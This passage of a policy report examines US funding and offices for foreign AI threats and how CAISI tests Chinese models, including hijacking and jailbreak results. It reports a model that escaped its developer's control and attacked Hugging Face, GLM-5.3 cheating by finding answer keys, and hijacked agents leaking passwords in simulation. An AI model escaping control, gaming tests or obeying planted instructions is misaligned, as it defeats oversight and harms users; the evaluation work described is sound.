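Cuts elsewhere at NIST could offset some of CAISI's gains, because its tasks include working with other NIST staff on guidelines and standards. The cybersecurity program would have slightly less money to help CAISI secure AI systems. Cuts to biotechnology could also leave fewer colleagues to advise CAISI on biological risks, although NIST plans to keep the number of biotechnology positions unchanged and reduce contracts, grants and supplies instead.

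### What the House and Senate committees did

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST about $1.3 billion, far more than the president requested, but the difference would go to restoring the manufacturing partnership and to $274.6 million in earmarks. The laboratory programs would get $725.4 million, nearly $4 million less than the request.

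A House Appropriations Committee summary lists AI among the emerging technologies the bill invests in. But to give CAISI the full $27 million under this bill, NIST would have to cut its other laboratory work slightly more than the president proposed. The extra money for NIST would not make it easier to fund both.

The Senate Appropriations Committee took six months longer, releasing its bill on November 12. It marked the text as a draft "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The bill would provide $81.1 billion for the agencies it covers. BIS, the export control agency, would get $414.2 million of that, about fifteen times the request for CAISI.

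The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with general support for AI research at NIST and two other agencies, which doesn't reserve any money for CAISI. As in 2026, the figure that matters most to the center will be in the explanatory statement for whatever final bill the two chambers agree on.

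### What the stopgap means for CAISI

CAISI began fiscal 2027 under the continuing resolution that runs to December 11, because neither committee's bill is law. The Senate passed the resolution on August 8, the House passed it on September 1, and Trump signed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

Like most stopgaps, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) bars new projects and requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going. CAISI can keep testing models because it did so in 2026. But CAISI doesn't get the requested $16 million, and without that money NIST can hardly fill the 34 new positions.

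Congress let some Commerce Department programs, such as the 2030 census and a weather satellite program, spend faster than the usual rate to stay on schedule. CAISI has no such exception, so it gets about $2 million for the period to December 11.

Congress had not replaced the resolution by December 7. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap "until sometime in February or March", according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The White House had reportedly suggested March 31 as the end date, and its published priorities for exceptions included missile defense and fighting wildfires.

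The two chambers also disagreed about how to pass a new stopgap. Rosenberg (2026) wrote in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that Senate leaders wanted to combine it with defense, farm and other legislation, while House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill.

A stopgap to March 31 would hold CAISI at the old rate for half the fiscal year. If Congress then provided the full $27 million, the center would still have most of the increase but only six months to hire people and sign contracts. NIST could probably carry some of the money into the next year, as it has with other research funds. If Congress instead extended the stopgap through September, as it did in 2025, CAISI would have a fourth year at about $10 million.

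### Should Congress authorize $20 million or $100 million?

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 through 2032. That is twice its recent appropriation but $7 million less than the president wants for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed.

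The higher figure had support from both parties. Lofgren said she would have voted for it. Brian Babin of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, also favored more than $20 million, but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill".

Babin was probably referring to a practice often called "cut-go". House Republican leaders generally expect a bill that authorizes new spending to reduce another authorization by the same amount, and they can keep a bill that doesn't comply from reaching a vote. At $100 million a year, the sponsors would have to offset $600 million over six years, compared with $120 million at the lower level. The practice can hold down a program's official ceiling before appropriators consider its needs.

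Obernolte returned to the subject in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. He told Kratsios the center would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" but didn't endorse a figure.

Congress could appropriate $10 million for the center next year whether the ceiling was $20 million or $100 million, so the choice would matter less to that year's budget than those debating it suggest. But with the lower ceiling, appropriators who wanted to hold down spending could cite $20 million as Congress's own judgment of what the center should get, and the administration would have to explain why it was asking for more.

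### Other money the center could use

NIST doesn't always use its AI money in the year it receives it. In fiscal 2025 it had $51.0 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million. For 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, by drawing on earlier balances. NIST's director could give CAISI a share of those balances, but they are better suited to one-time purchases, such as equipment, than to salaries, which continue every year.

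The director could also try to move funds from another NIST program in the same account. The 2026 law requires agencies to follow Congress's procedures for reallocating money and to get the appropriations committees' approval to cut any program listed in the explanatory statement. Other NIST programs would also have good reason to resist, because laboratory budgets are shrinking.

NIST already receives $1.5 million a year from the Justice Department for its work on law enforcement standards. The Defense Department or an intelligence agency could similarly pay CAISI, for instance to test models for a particular military risk. This might be the quickest way to expand the center's national security testing without waiting for a new appropriation for NIST. But the paying agency would choose the work, which could leave staff less time for public evaluations and voluntary standards.

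**NIST's other AI centers.** In December 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two AI centers that it runs with MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centers for the government. That is twice CAISI's annual appropriation. One center works on AI in manufacturing and the other on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST also plans an institute on AI for resilient manufacturing, with money from its $37 million Manufacturing USA program.

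None of that spending should be counted in CAISI's budget. The infrastructure center could still help CAISI, since a test of a model's hacking ability is more informative if the testers know how power stations and water systems are defended in practice. CAISI would need an agreement with MITRE or NIST to use that expertise, and would probably have to spend some of its own $10 million on the joint work.

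## US offices that watch foreign AI threats

Threat offices search embassy reports, intercepted messages, informants' accounts and applications to buy American chips for signs of what users of foreign AI models plan to do. CAISI can learn little about those plans by running the models.

A threat office differs from CAISI in that it would lose most of its AI work if every foreign government were friendly. CAISI would still have plenty to do, because an American model can also help someone build a weapon.

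The main US offices that watch foreign AI threats all cover other subjects too, such as satellites, spies and smuggled goods, so their budgets usually don't list the money for foreign AI separately.

| Office | Part in watching foreign AI | Main legal basis | Public budget figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Emerging Threats, State Department | Diplomacy about adversaries' use of new technologies | Secretary of state's reorganization | $3.8 million requested for 2027, without salaries |
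| AI Security Center, National Security Agency (NSA) | Protecting American AI with the help of foreign intelligence | Statute | None |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Setting priorities and combining agencies' judgments | Statute | $568 million proposed for one account in 2027 |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigating espionage and theft in the United States | Statute and presidential order | More than $10 billion a year for the whole agency |
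| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Deciding who abroad may buy controlled technology | Statute | $414.2 million in the Senate's 2027 spending bill |

### The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats

The State Department launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026, nearly a year after Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced it in his plan to reorganize the department, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. A State Department job notice gives the bureau's mission as "anticipating and responding to national security challenges from adversary use of new technologies". It covers cyberspace, outer space, critical infrastructure, the undersea domain, quantum technologies and AI. Because Rubio created the bureau through a reorganization, a later secretary could probably dissolve it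 the same way.

Jacobs's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* lists five offices in the bureau: cybersecurity, critical infrastructure security, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. AI has no office of its own. It fits best under disruptive technology, but a model that writes attack programs would also concern the cybersecurity office.

Anny Vu, a career diplomat, heads the bureau. She ultimately reports to Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Officials said the bureau would focus on China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and foreign terrorist organizations. Of these, only China develops models close to the frontier. The others are more likely to use models built elsewhere, so the bureau has to track who uses AI as well as who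 develops it. That could include a terrorist group's use of a French or American model.

### What diplomats can do that testers cannot

CAISI can publish a finding about a Chinese model, but it has no authority to raise it with the Chinese government. Diplomats can raise it, ask an ally to keep the model off its military networks, or negotiate a common rule on how governments use AI.

Diplomats can also find out things that testing doesn't reveal. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) for fiscal 2027 reports 254 diplomatic posts. An officer at one of them can ask which Chinese model the local tax authority or telephone company is about to buy, while CAISI is mostly limited to public download counts.

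The advertised post at the bureau requires a Top Secret clearance and access to especially restricted intelligence. Someone with both can compare a model's public test results with what the intelligence agencies know about its developer.

The department can also send the same message worldwide. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*, it circulated talking points to answer talk of an American "kill switch", after the administration's efforts to control AI companies' models caused a backlash abroad. The backlash complicates the new bureau's work, because diplomats who warn a government against depending on Chinese AI now have to explain why depending on American AI is safer.

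The bureau cannot force a foreign government to do anything. Damon Small, a board member of the security company Xcape, told Computer Weekly that the bureau's early work would probably emphasize sanctions and treaties. But the State Department has put its $11.8 million for additional sanctions work in another bureau, Economic and Business Affairs, so the new bureau would presumably need that bureau's help.

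Small also doubted that diplomats could handle technical problems, and compared hiring cybersecurity experts into the department to asking a diplomat to repair a crashing computer. The job notice partly supports his view, since it lists experience in foreign policy and in improving how a bureau runs, but no technical degree, and is open mainly to current department employees. But the notice covers only one post, and repairing computers isn't the bureau's job. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, helps companies and other agencies with technical defense.

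Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, approved of treating AI and cyberattacks as arms control problems but thought diplomacy too slow for them. People around the world can copy an open-weight model within hours of its release. Governments usually take years to agree on a treaty, although the bureau can send a warning quickly.

### The bureau's money and posts

The State Department disclosed neither a budget nor a staff count at the bureau's launch. Its budget justification, dated April, puts the bureau's funds at $4.297 million for fiscal 2026 and requests $3.839 million for 2027 to "sustain current operations".

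The apparent 11 percent cut may be an accounting effect. The department estimated each bureau's 2026 share from assumptions it had used during a continuing resolution, and it attributes such decreases to a change in the 2026 baseline.

Neither figure includes the pay of the bureau's American employees, which comes from a central account of $3.5 billion. The $3.8 million presumably covers things like travel, contracts and supplies. The department hasn't published how many people work in the bureau.

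It does request $9.2 million for 32 new civil service posts, or $287,500 a post. The posts are divided among the Bureau of Emerging Threats, the under secretary's office and the bureau that handles military relations. Even if the new bureau got all 32, its visible funding would total only about $13 million.

Some spending elsewhere in the department should help the bureau. The request includes $7.8 million, twice the bureau's own funds, for more secure rooms where staff of the under secretary's bureaus can read highly classified material. The department's intelligence arm, the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, would get $27.2 million more than in 2026. Most of that would go to secure networks, and little or none to analysts who might study foreign AI.

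The department created the new bureau by restructuring the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which would keep $5.4 million. The two bureaus will have to decide which of them handles which issues, since a dispute over a Chinese cloud service, for example, can involve both trade and espionage.

### The plan from 2021

Rubio's bureau resembles one that the first Trump administration tried to create. The State Department told Congress in June 2019 that it wanted a bureau for cyberspace security and emerging technologies, with 80 full-time staff and a projected budget of $20.8 million (Bugos, 2021, *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau*). Like Rubio's bureau, it would have reported to the under secretary for arms control.

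Eliot Engel, the New York Democrat who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put a hold on the plan because he argued that the bureau would focus too narrowly on security and neglect economic interests and internet freedom. In September 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also objected that the department had not involved other agencies in its planning, which raised the risk of duplicated work.

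Secretary of State Mike Pompeo approved the bureau anyway. The State Department's *Secretary Pompeo Approves New Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies Bureau* (2021) announced his decision on January 7, less than two weeks before he left office. The bureau's purposes included "prevailing in strategic cyber competition". Three weeks later, GAO found that the department still hadn't established the bureau. Pompeo's successor, Antony Blinken, reviewed the plan and in 2022 opened the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy instead, outside the arms control under secretary's group.

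The 2021 plan's budget of $20.8 million was more than five times that of Rubio's bureau, but it almost certainly included salaries. It came to $260,000 for each of the plan's 80 people, close to what the department now requests for a new post. Counting salaries and ignoring inflation, the present bureau would cost as much as the 2021 plan if it employed about 59 people. The plan would also have added far fewer than 80 diplomats to the subject, because most of the 80 would have moved from two existing offices.

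GAO's objection applies again. When the new bureau opened, the department had not explained how it would work alongside CISA and the NSA.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. The center applies to AI what the NSA has learned from intercepting foreign communications and helping protect the government's most sensitive networks. Companies that hold model weights are obvious targets for foreign spies, because anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it.

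For example, the NSA might learn from an intercepted message that a foreign intelligence service was looking for a way into one of those companies. Before warning the company, the NSA would have to remove anything that showed how it had obtained the message. The company might then receive only a list of internet addresses to block, and would have to act on it without seeing the evidence behind it.

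The center also publishes advice for a wider audience. With US and foreign partner agencies, it issued an April 2024 guide to deploying AI systems securely and a May 2025 guide to protecting the data that AI systems use.

Congress wrote the center into law in December 2024, which gives it a firmer legal basis than CAISI. A year later, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the annual defense act, required the NSA's director to develop guidance to defend AI technologies from theft by "nation-state adversaries". To do so, the director must identify weaknesses that foreign states could use to steal or sabotage advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most if obtained, and ways to detect an attack and recover from it.

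The duty is loose and has no deadline. The director must "publish" the guidance but may do so at a classified level and decides who receives it, so the NSA could comply without releasing any of it to the public. Companies don't have to follow it. The director may also give outside partners computing power, which could help a small research group more than written advice.

Nobody outside the government can work out the center's budget. The annual intelligence authorization act puts most of the amounts it authorizes in a classified schedule, which the president may disclose only in narrow circumstances. The law requires the government to publish a total for the national intelligence program, which was $76.5 billion for fiscal 2024, but that total is too large to show whether the center has a hundred employees or a thousand.

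### The intelligence director, the FBI and the export control bureau

The director of national intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and sets priorities for what they collect. The National Intelligence Council, part of the director's office, combines the agencies' views into assessments for the president and other officials. The council would be the natural body to write a single assessment of the Chinese military's progress in AI if the government wanted one.

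The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would authorize $568 million for the director of national intelligence's management account, plus more in the classified schedule. The account covers much more than AI. The bill would also close some of the director's technology units, including one for innovation, and give the office new work on AI exports.

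The FBI handles foreign espionage inside the United States. If a Chinese company paid an engineer at an American laboratory to copy model weights, the FBI would investigate and federal prosecutors would decide whether to bring charges.

Economic espionage is a more serious charge than ordinary theft of trade secrets. It generally covers stealing them for a foreign government, its agents or organizations it substantially controls. Prosecutors may struggle to prove that a private AI company belongs in that group. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would extend the law to any organization based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would also make knowingly sending a trade secret abroad without permission a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

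BIS learns about foreign AI through its licensing work. Companies applying to export advanced chips name the buyer and the intended use, and BIS can see from many applications together which countries are building large data centers. The bureau also investigates smuggling. The Senate's spending bill would give BIS $414.2 million, but that would also pay for controls on other goods, such as machine tools and aircraft parts, so the AI share is unknown.

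BIS depends on the intelligence agencies to learn what happens to many chips after export. The Senate's intelligence bill would bring those agencies closer to BIS by placing a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department, with intelligence staff and secure links for discussing material up to top secret. CAISI, in the same department, might benefit too. But the bill would only require the director of national intelligence to "seek to establish" the office by January 1, 2028.

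### What the Senate's intelligence bill would add

The bill has eleven sections under its AI heading. Several concern the intelligence agencies' own use of AI, for instance in choosing military targets. The rest would mostly order research, reports and new ways of sharing information about foreign threats. None would create a single office for foreign AI. Elsewhere, though, the bill would set up a task force of up to 25 people to warn of Chinese aggression against Taiwan.

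The most practical change for American developers may be a three-year trial in which the AI Security Center shares intelligence with them. The intelligence would cover attempts to steal or sabotage AI systems and to copy a model's abilities by querying it. The center would write procedures for lowering the classification of its reports, such as adding a summary that people with less access can read. Companies could use the information only for defense.

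Only companies and people that already supply AI services or infrastructure to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department could take part in the program. A start-up that didn't supply them would get no warnings, even if foreign spies were already inside its network.

Another section would have the AI Security Center open a secure computing test bed for AI security research. Outside researchers could use it at a subsidized price, and could examine unreleased commercial models there if the developers agreed. Other federal agencies would pay the cost of their use.

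This would bring the NSA further into CAISI's main work. CAISI could use the test bed but would have to pay for it from its own small budget. The section also directs the NSA to rely as far as practicable on resources provided under Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110, so the drafters seem to have worked from an old text.

Section 708 would require the intelligence agencies' research organization to study what might happen when an adversary's AI dealt directly with American intelligence systems that contain AI. An attacking agent might, for example, persuade a defending one to hand over a file. Researchers would try such attacks in isolated environments. The work would have to begin within 90 days of the bill becoming law, if Congress funded it.

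Section 709 would probably change policy more. It would require the director of national intelligence to assess the risks in writing at least 90 days before the commerce secretary licensed an export of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights. The assessment would go to the president and the intelligence committees, and would cover the buyer's ties to China and Russia, any suspected earlier transfers, and whether the United States could quickly detect a leak.

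The director could not block a sale under this section, but the waiting period would give Congress time to object. The text has no exception for close allies or small orders, so analysts might spend much of their time on routine licenses. They would also have to write an assessment before the United States joined any "agreement on artificial intelligence" with a foreign government. Read literally, that phrase could include a plan for CAISI and UK AISI to test models together.

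Section 710 deals with security flaws that the government discovers. When an agency finds one in widely used software, it can tell the maker, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. A group of agencies weighs such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The NSA's director would have 90 days to decide whether this process can handle flaws in AI systems, including ways around a model's safeguards. If it can't, the director might have to create one that can. The NSA would also brief Congress on how many software flaws AI is now finding, because a secret flaw is less useful to a spy agency if an attacker's AI will soon find it too.

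Section 711 applies to models from any country, though it sounds like a ban on foreign ones. It would require intelligence agencies to remove from their systems any model that produces sexual images of children, or intimate images of adults without their consent, unless the agency added safeguards or got a waiver. A model could fail this test by falling short of NIST's voluntary guidance on generative AI, so the guidance would become binding in this one setting.

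The Senate Intelligence Committee reported the bill on May 20, 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar that day. Congress passed the two previous intelligence authorization acts as parts of the annual defense act and may do the same with this one. If it isn't enacted, it will lapse in early January, like the bills on CAISI.

### Who does what when a Chinese model comes out

If a Chinese company released an open-weight model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, CAISI could download it and start testing the same day. The NSA could run its own classified tests, and neither would need to wait for the other. CAISI might compare the model with American ones, while the NSA would want to know whether the model could break into a particular military network.

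Several agencies can investigate the company. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) can recruit informants abroad, and the NSA can intercept messages between the company and the Chinese military. BIS gets involved if the developers seem to have used smuggled chips, and the FBI does if someone stole code from an American laboratory. If the Chinese company trained its model on the outputs of a stronger American one, a technique called distillation, the American developer may hold the best evidence, because its records would include the questions the company put to its model.

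The United States could tell allies about the model in two ways. It shares intelligence with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance, which issued a joint warning about AI in June 2026 (Berger, 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). Most other countries would probably hear from an American embassy, perhaps with a text from the Bureau of Emerging Threats. Embassies can reach far more governments, but they have to leave out most of the secret evidence, so their warnings may be less convincing.

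No office clearly has the job of combining this evidence for the public. CAISI might find that a model writes insecure code when a prompt mentions Taiwan, while the NSA might know that its developer's engineers meet regularly with Chinese intelligence officers. The National Intelligence Council could judge whether the insecure code was deliberate, but it writes mainly for officials. CAISI can address the public, but it can't reveal the NSA's evidence. A hospital choosing a model might therefore see a test score without learning what the government suspected.

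It is also unclear who would track the model after its release. CAISI and the embassies would each see only part of its spread. Within weeks, programmers in other countries may remove the model's safeguards and rename it. If a criminal group in a country friendly to the United States then used the altered copy to attack American banks, the FBI would investigate. Before the attacks, the Bureau of Emerging Threats might not watch the group, since the bureau's stated priorities are four governments and foreign terrorist organizations, and CAISI would have to notice the copy among thousands of others.

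## How foreign AI models are tested and tracked

CAISI published six assessments of foreign AI models between September 2025 and September 2026, all covering models from China. Comparing these models fairly with American ones takes a lot of preparation. CAISI explained its method most fully in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

### From download to score

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. A wrong setting can lower a model's scores, so CAISI checked its setup by repeating two of Z.ai's published tests, and its scores matched Z.ai's.

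CAISI could have sent its questions to Z.ai's online service instead. That would have tested the product many customers use, including any filters Z.ai adds. But Z.ai would have seen the questions and could have altered the model during the test. CAISI acknowledges that the service might give different results, especially on safety. It can test closed American models only through their developers' services.

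The next step is to choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. ExploitBench, for example, presents 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and scores how far a model gets toward taking control. In PortBench, the model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the result works. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private because the answers to a public benchmark may be in a model's training data.

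Small choices can change the scores. Z.ai recommends a particular prompt for mathematics problems, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower.

A language model only produces text, so to attack a network or repair a program it needs software, often called a scaffold. The scaffold runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, repeating this until the model finishes or runs out of budget. CAISI generally uses the same simple scaffold for every model, which keeps the comparison even but may not show the most each model can do. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that finding a model's highest ability requires experiments with different setups.

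Budgets must also match. CAISI measures them in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens count at 23 percent, and all input tokens, including text the model rereads, count at a further 2 percent. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens, takes in 500,000 new ones, and reaches 10 million total input tokens by rereading its growing record, it uses 515,000 weighted tokens, about half of what CAISI allows for a PortBench task.

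Someone also has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did, which IFP warns can run to hundreds of pages. They can reveal that a model may have failed because the question was flawed, succeeded by brute force, or cheated, for instance by finding an answer key on the test machine. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught Z.ai's next model cheating. CAISI has discussed such cheating on NIST's website, but its GLM-5.2 report doesn't mention a transcript check.

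To combine the results, CAISI borrows item response theory, a method designed for school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the test results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

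The method works even when some results are missing, because it can estimate how a model would have done on tasks it wasn't given. But a single ability score doesn't distinguish a model that is good at mathematics from one that is good at hacking, so CAISI calculates a separate score for cyber tasks.

Neither score includes cost or safety. CAISI compares costs only on tasks that both models solve, because a low cost is no advantage if the model fails. For safety, it runs two main kinds of test. In a hijacking test, the model works as an office assistant with made-up emails, calendars and documents, some of which contain an attacker's instructions, and CAISI records whether the model follows them. In a misuse test, the user is the attacker, and CAISI records whether the model refuses to help, with and without a jailbreak.

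### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI published the first and broadest assessment on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

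Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent.

CAISI also tested political slant with 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) put the rates at 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, which is still fairly low.

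In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the two models each solved 40 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. Kimi did better in mathematics, where it beat GPT-5 on one of the two tests, 93.1 percent to 91.8 percent.

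Kimi's political answers depended heavily on the language of the question. On average, they agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who asked only in English would have missed most of the slant. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

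### The assessments of 2026

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on May 1. DeepSeek's own tests had shown the model performing about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI found its performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro nearly matched the leading models on science and mathematics questions but solved only 46 percent of a partly private set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5.

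Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) noted that in the first assessment, GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. In the later assessment, V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more, so a buyer's saving would depend on the work.

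The GLM-5.2 assessment followed in July. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
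| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The models score similarly on the science and mathematics questions, all above 90, but they differ much more on long tasks that they carry out as agents.

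GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's 2025 models had. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, using the most effective one for each situation, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to keep inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI measured how detailed these answers were, not whether they were correct, so the result doesn't establish how much they would help someone build a weapon.

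On July 23, six days after that report, CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, its newer model, four days later. The testers ran only a few cyber evaluations because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

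The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack in a cyber range, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Nobody was defending the network, so the result applies best to small, badly protected companies.

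Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but withheld the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

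Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells competing models. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

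### How far behind are Chinese models?

Testers usually express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They find an American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one and count the time between the two releases. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and about four months behind on cyber tasks, where it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, released in February.

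| Models tested | Estimate by | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Cyber | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General ability | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 |
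| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Sebastian Raschka | General ability | About 3 |

Britain's figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The last two come from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) by the research group Epoch AI and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) by Sebastian Raschka, who used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. UK AISI, Epoch AI and Raschka measured the gap between open and closed models, which is close to the gap between China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

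The gap in general ability probably shrank during 2026, but less smoothly than it appears in the table. CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six, but its tests also changed. The May suite included the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek did badly, and the July scores left them out. Raschka's three-month estimate uses another set of benchmarks.

The cyber estimates follow no clear trend. Epoch AI's October figure is at the high end of the range UK AISI had found a few months earlier. One likely reason is that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, were much better at hacking than the models before them. UK AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would improve as much.

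On December 8, UK AISI reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new, harder cyber ranges, at about $42 per successful attack (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5. Testers had been using Mythos 5 since at least July, so the match doesn't mean the gap has closed.

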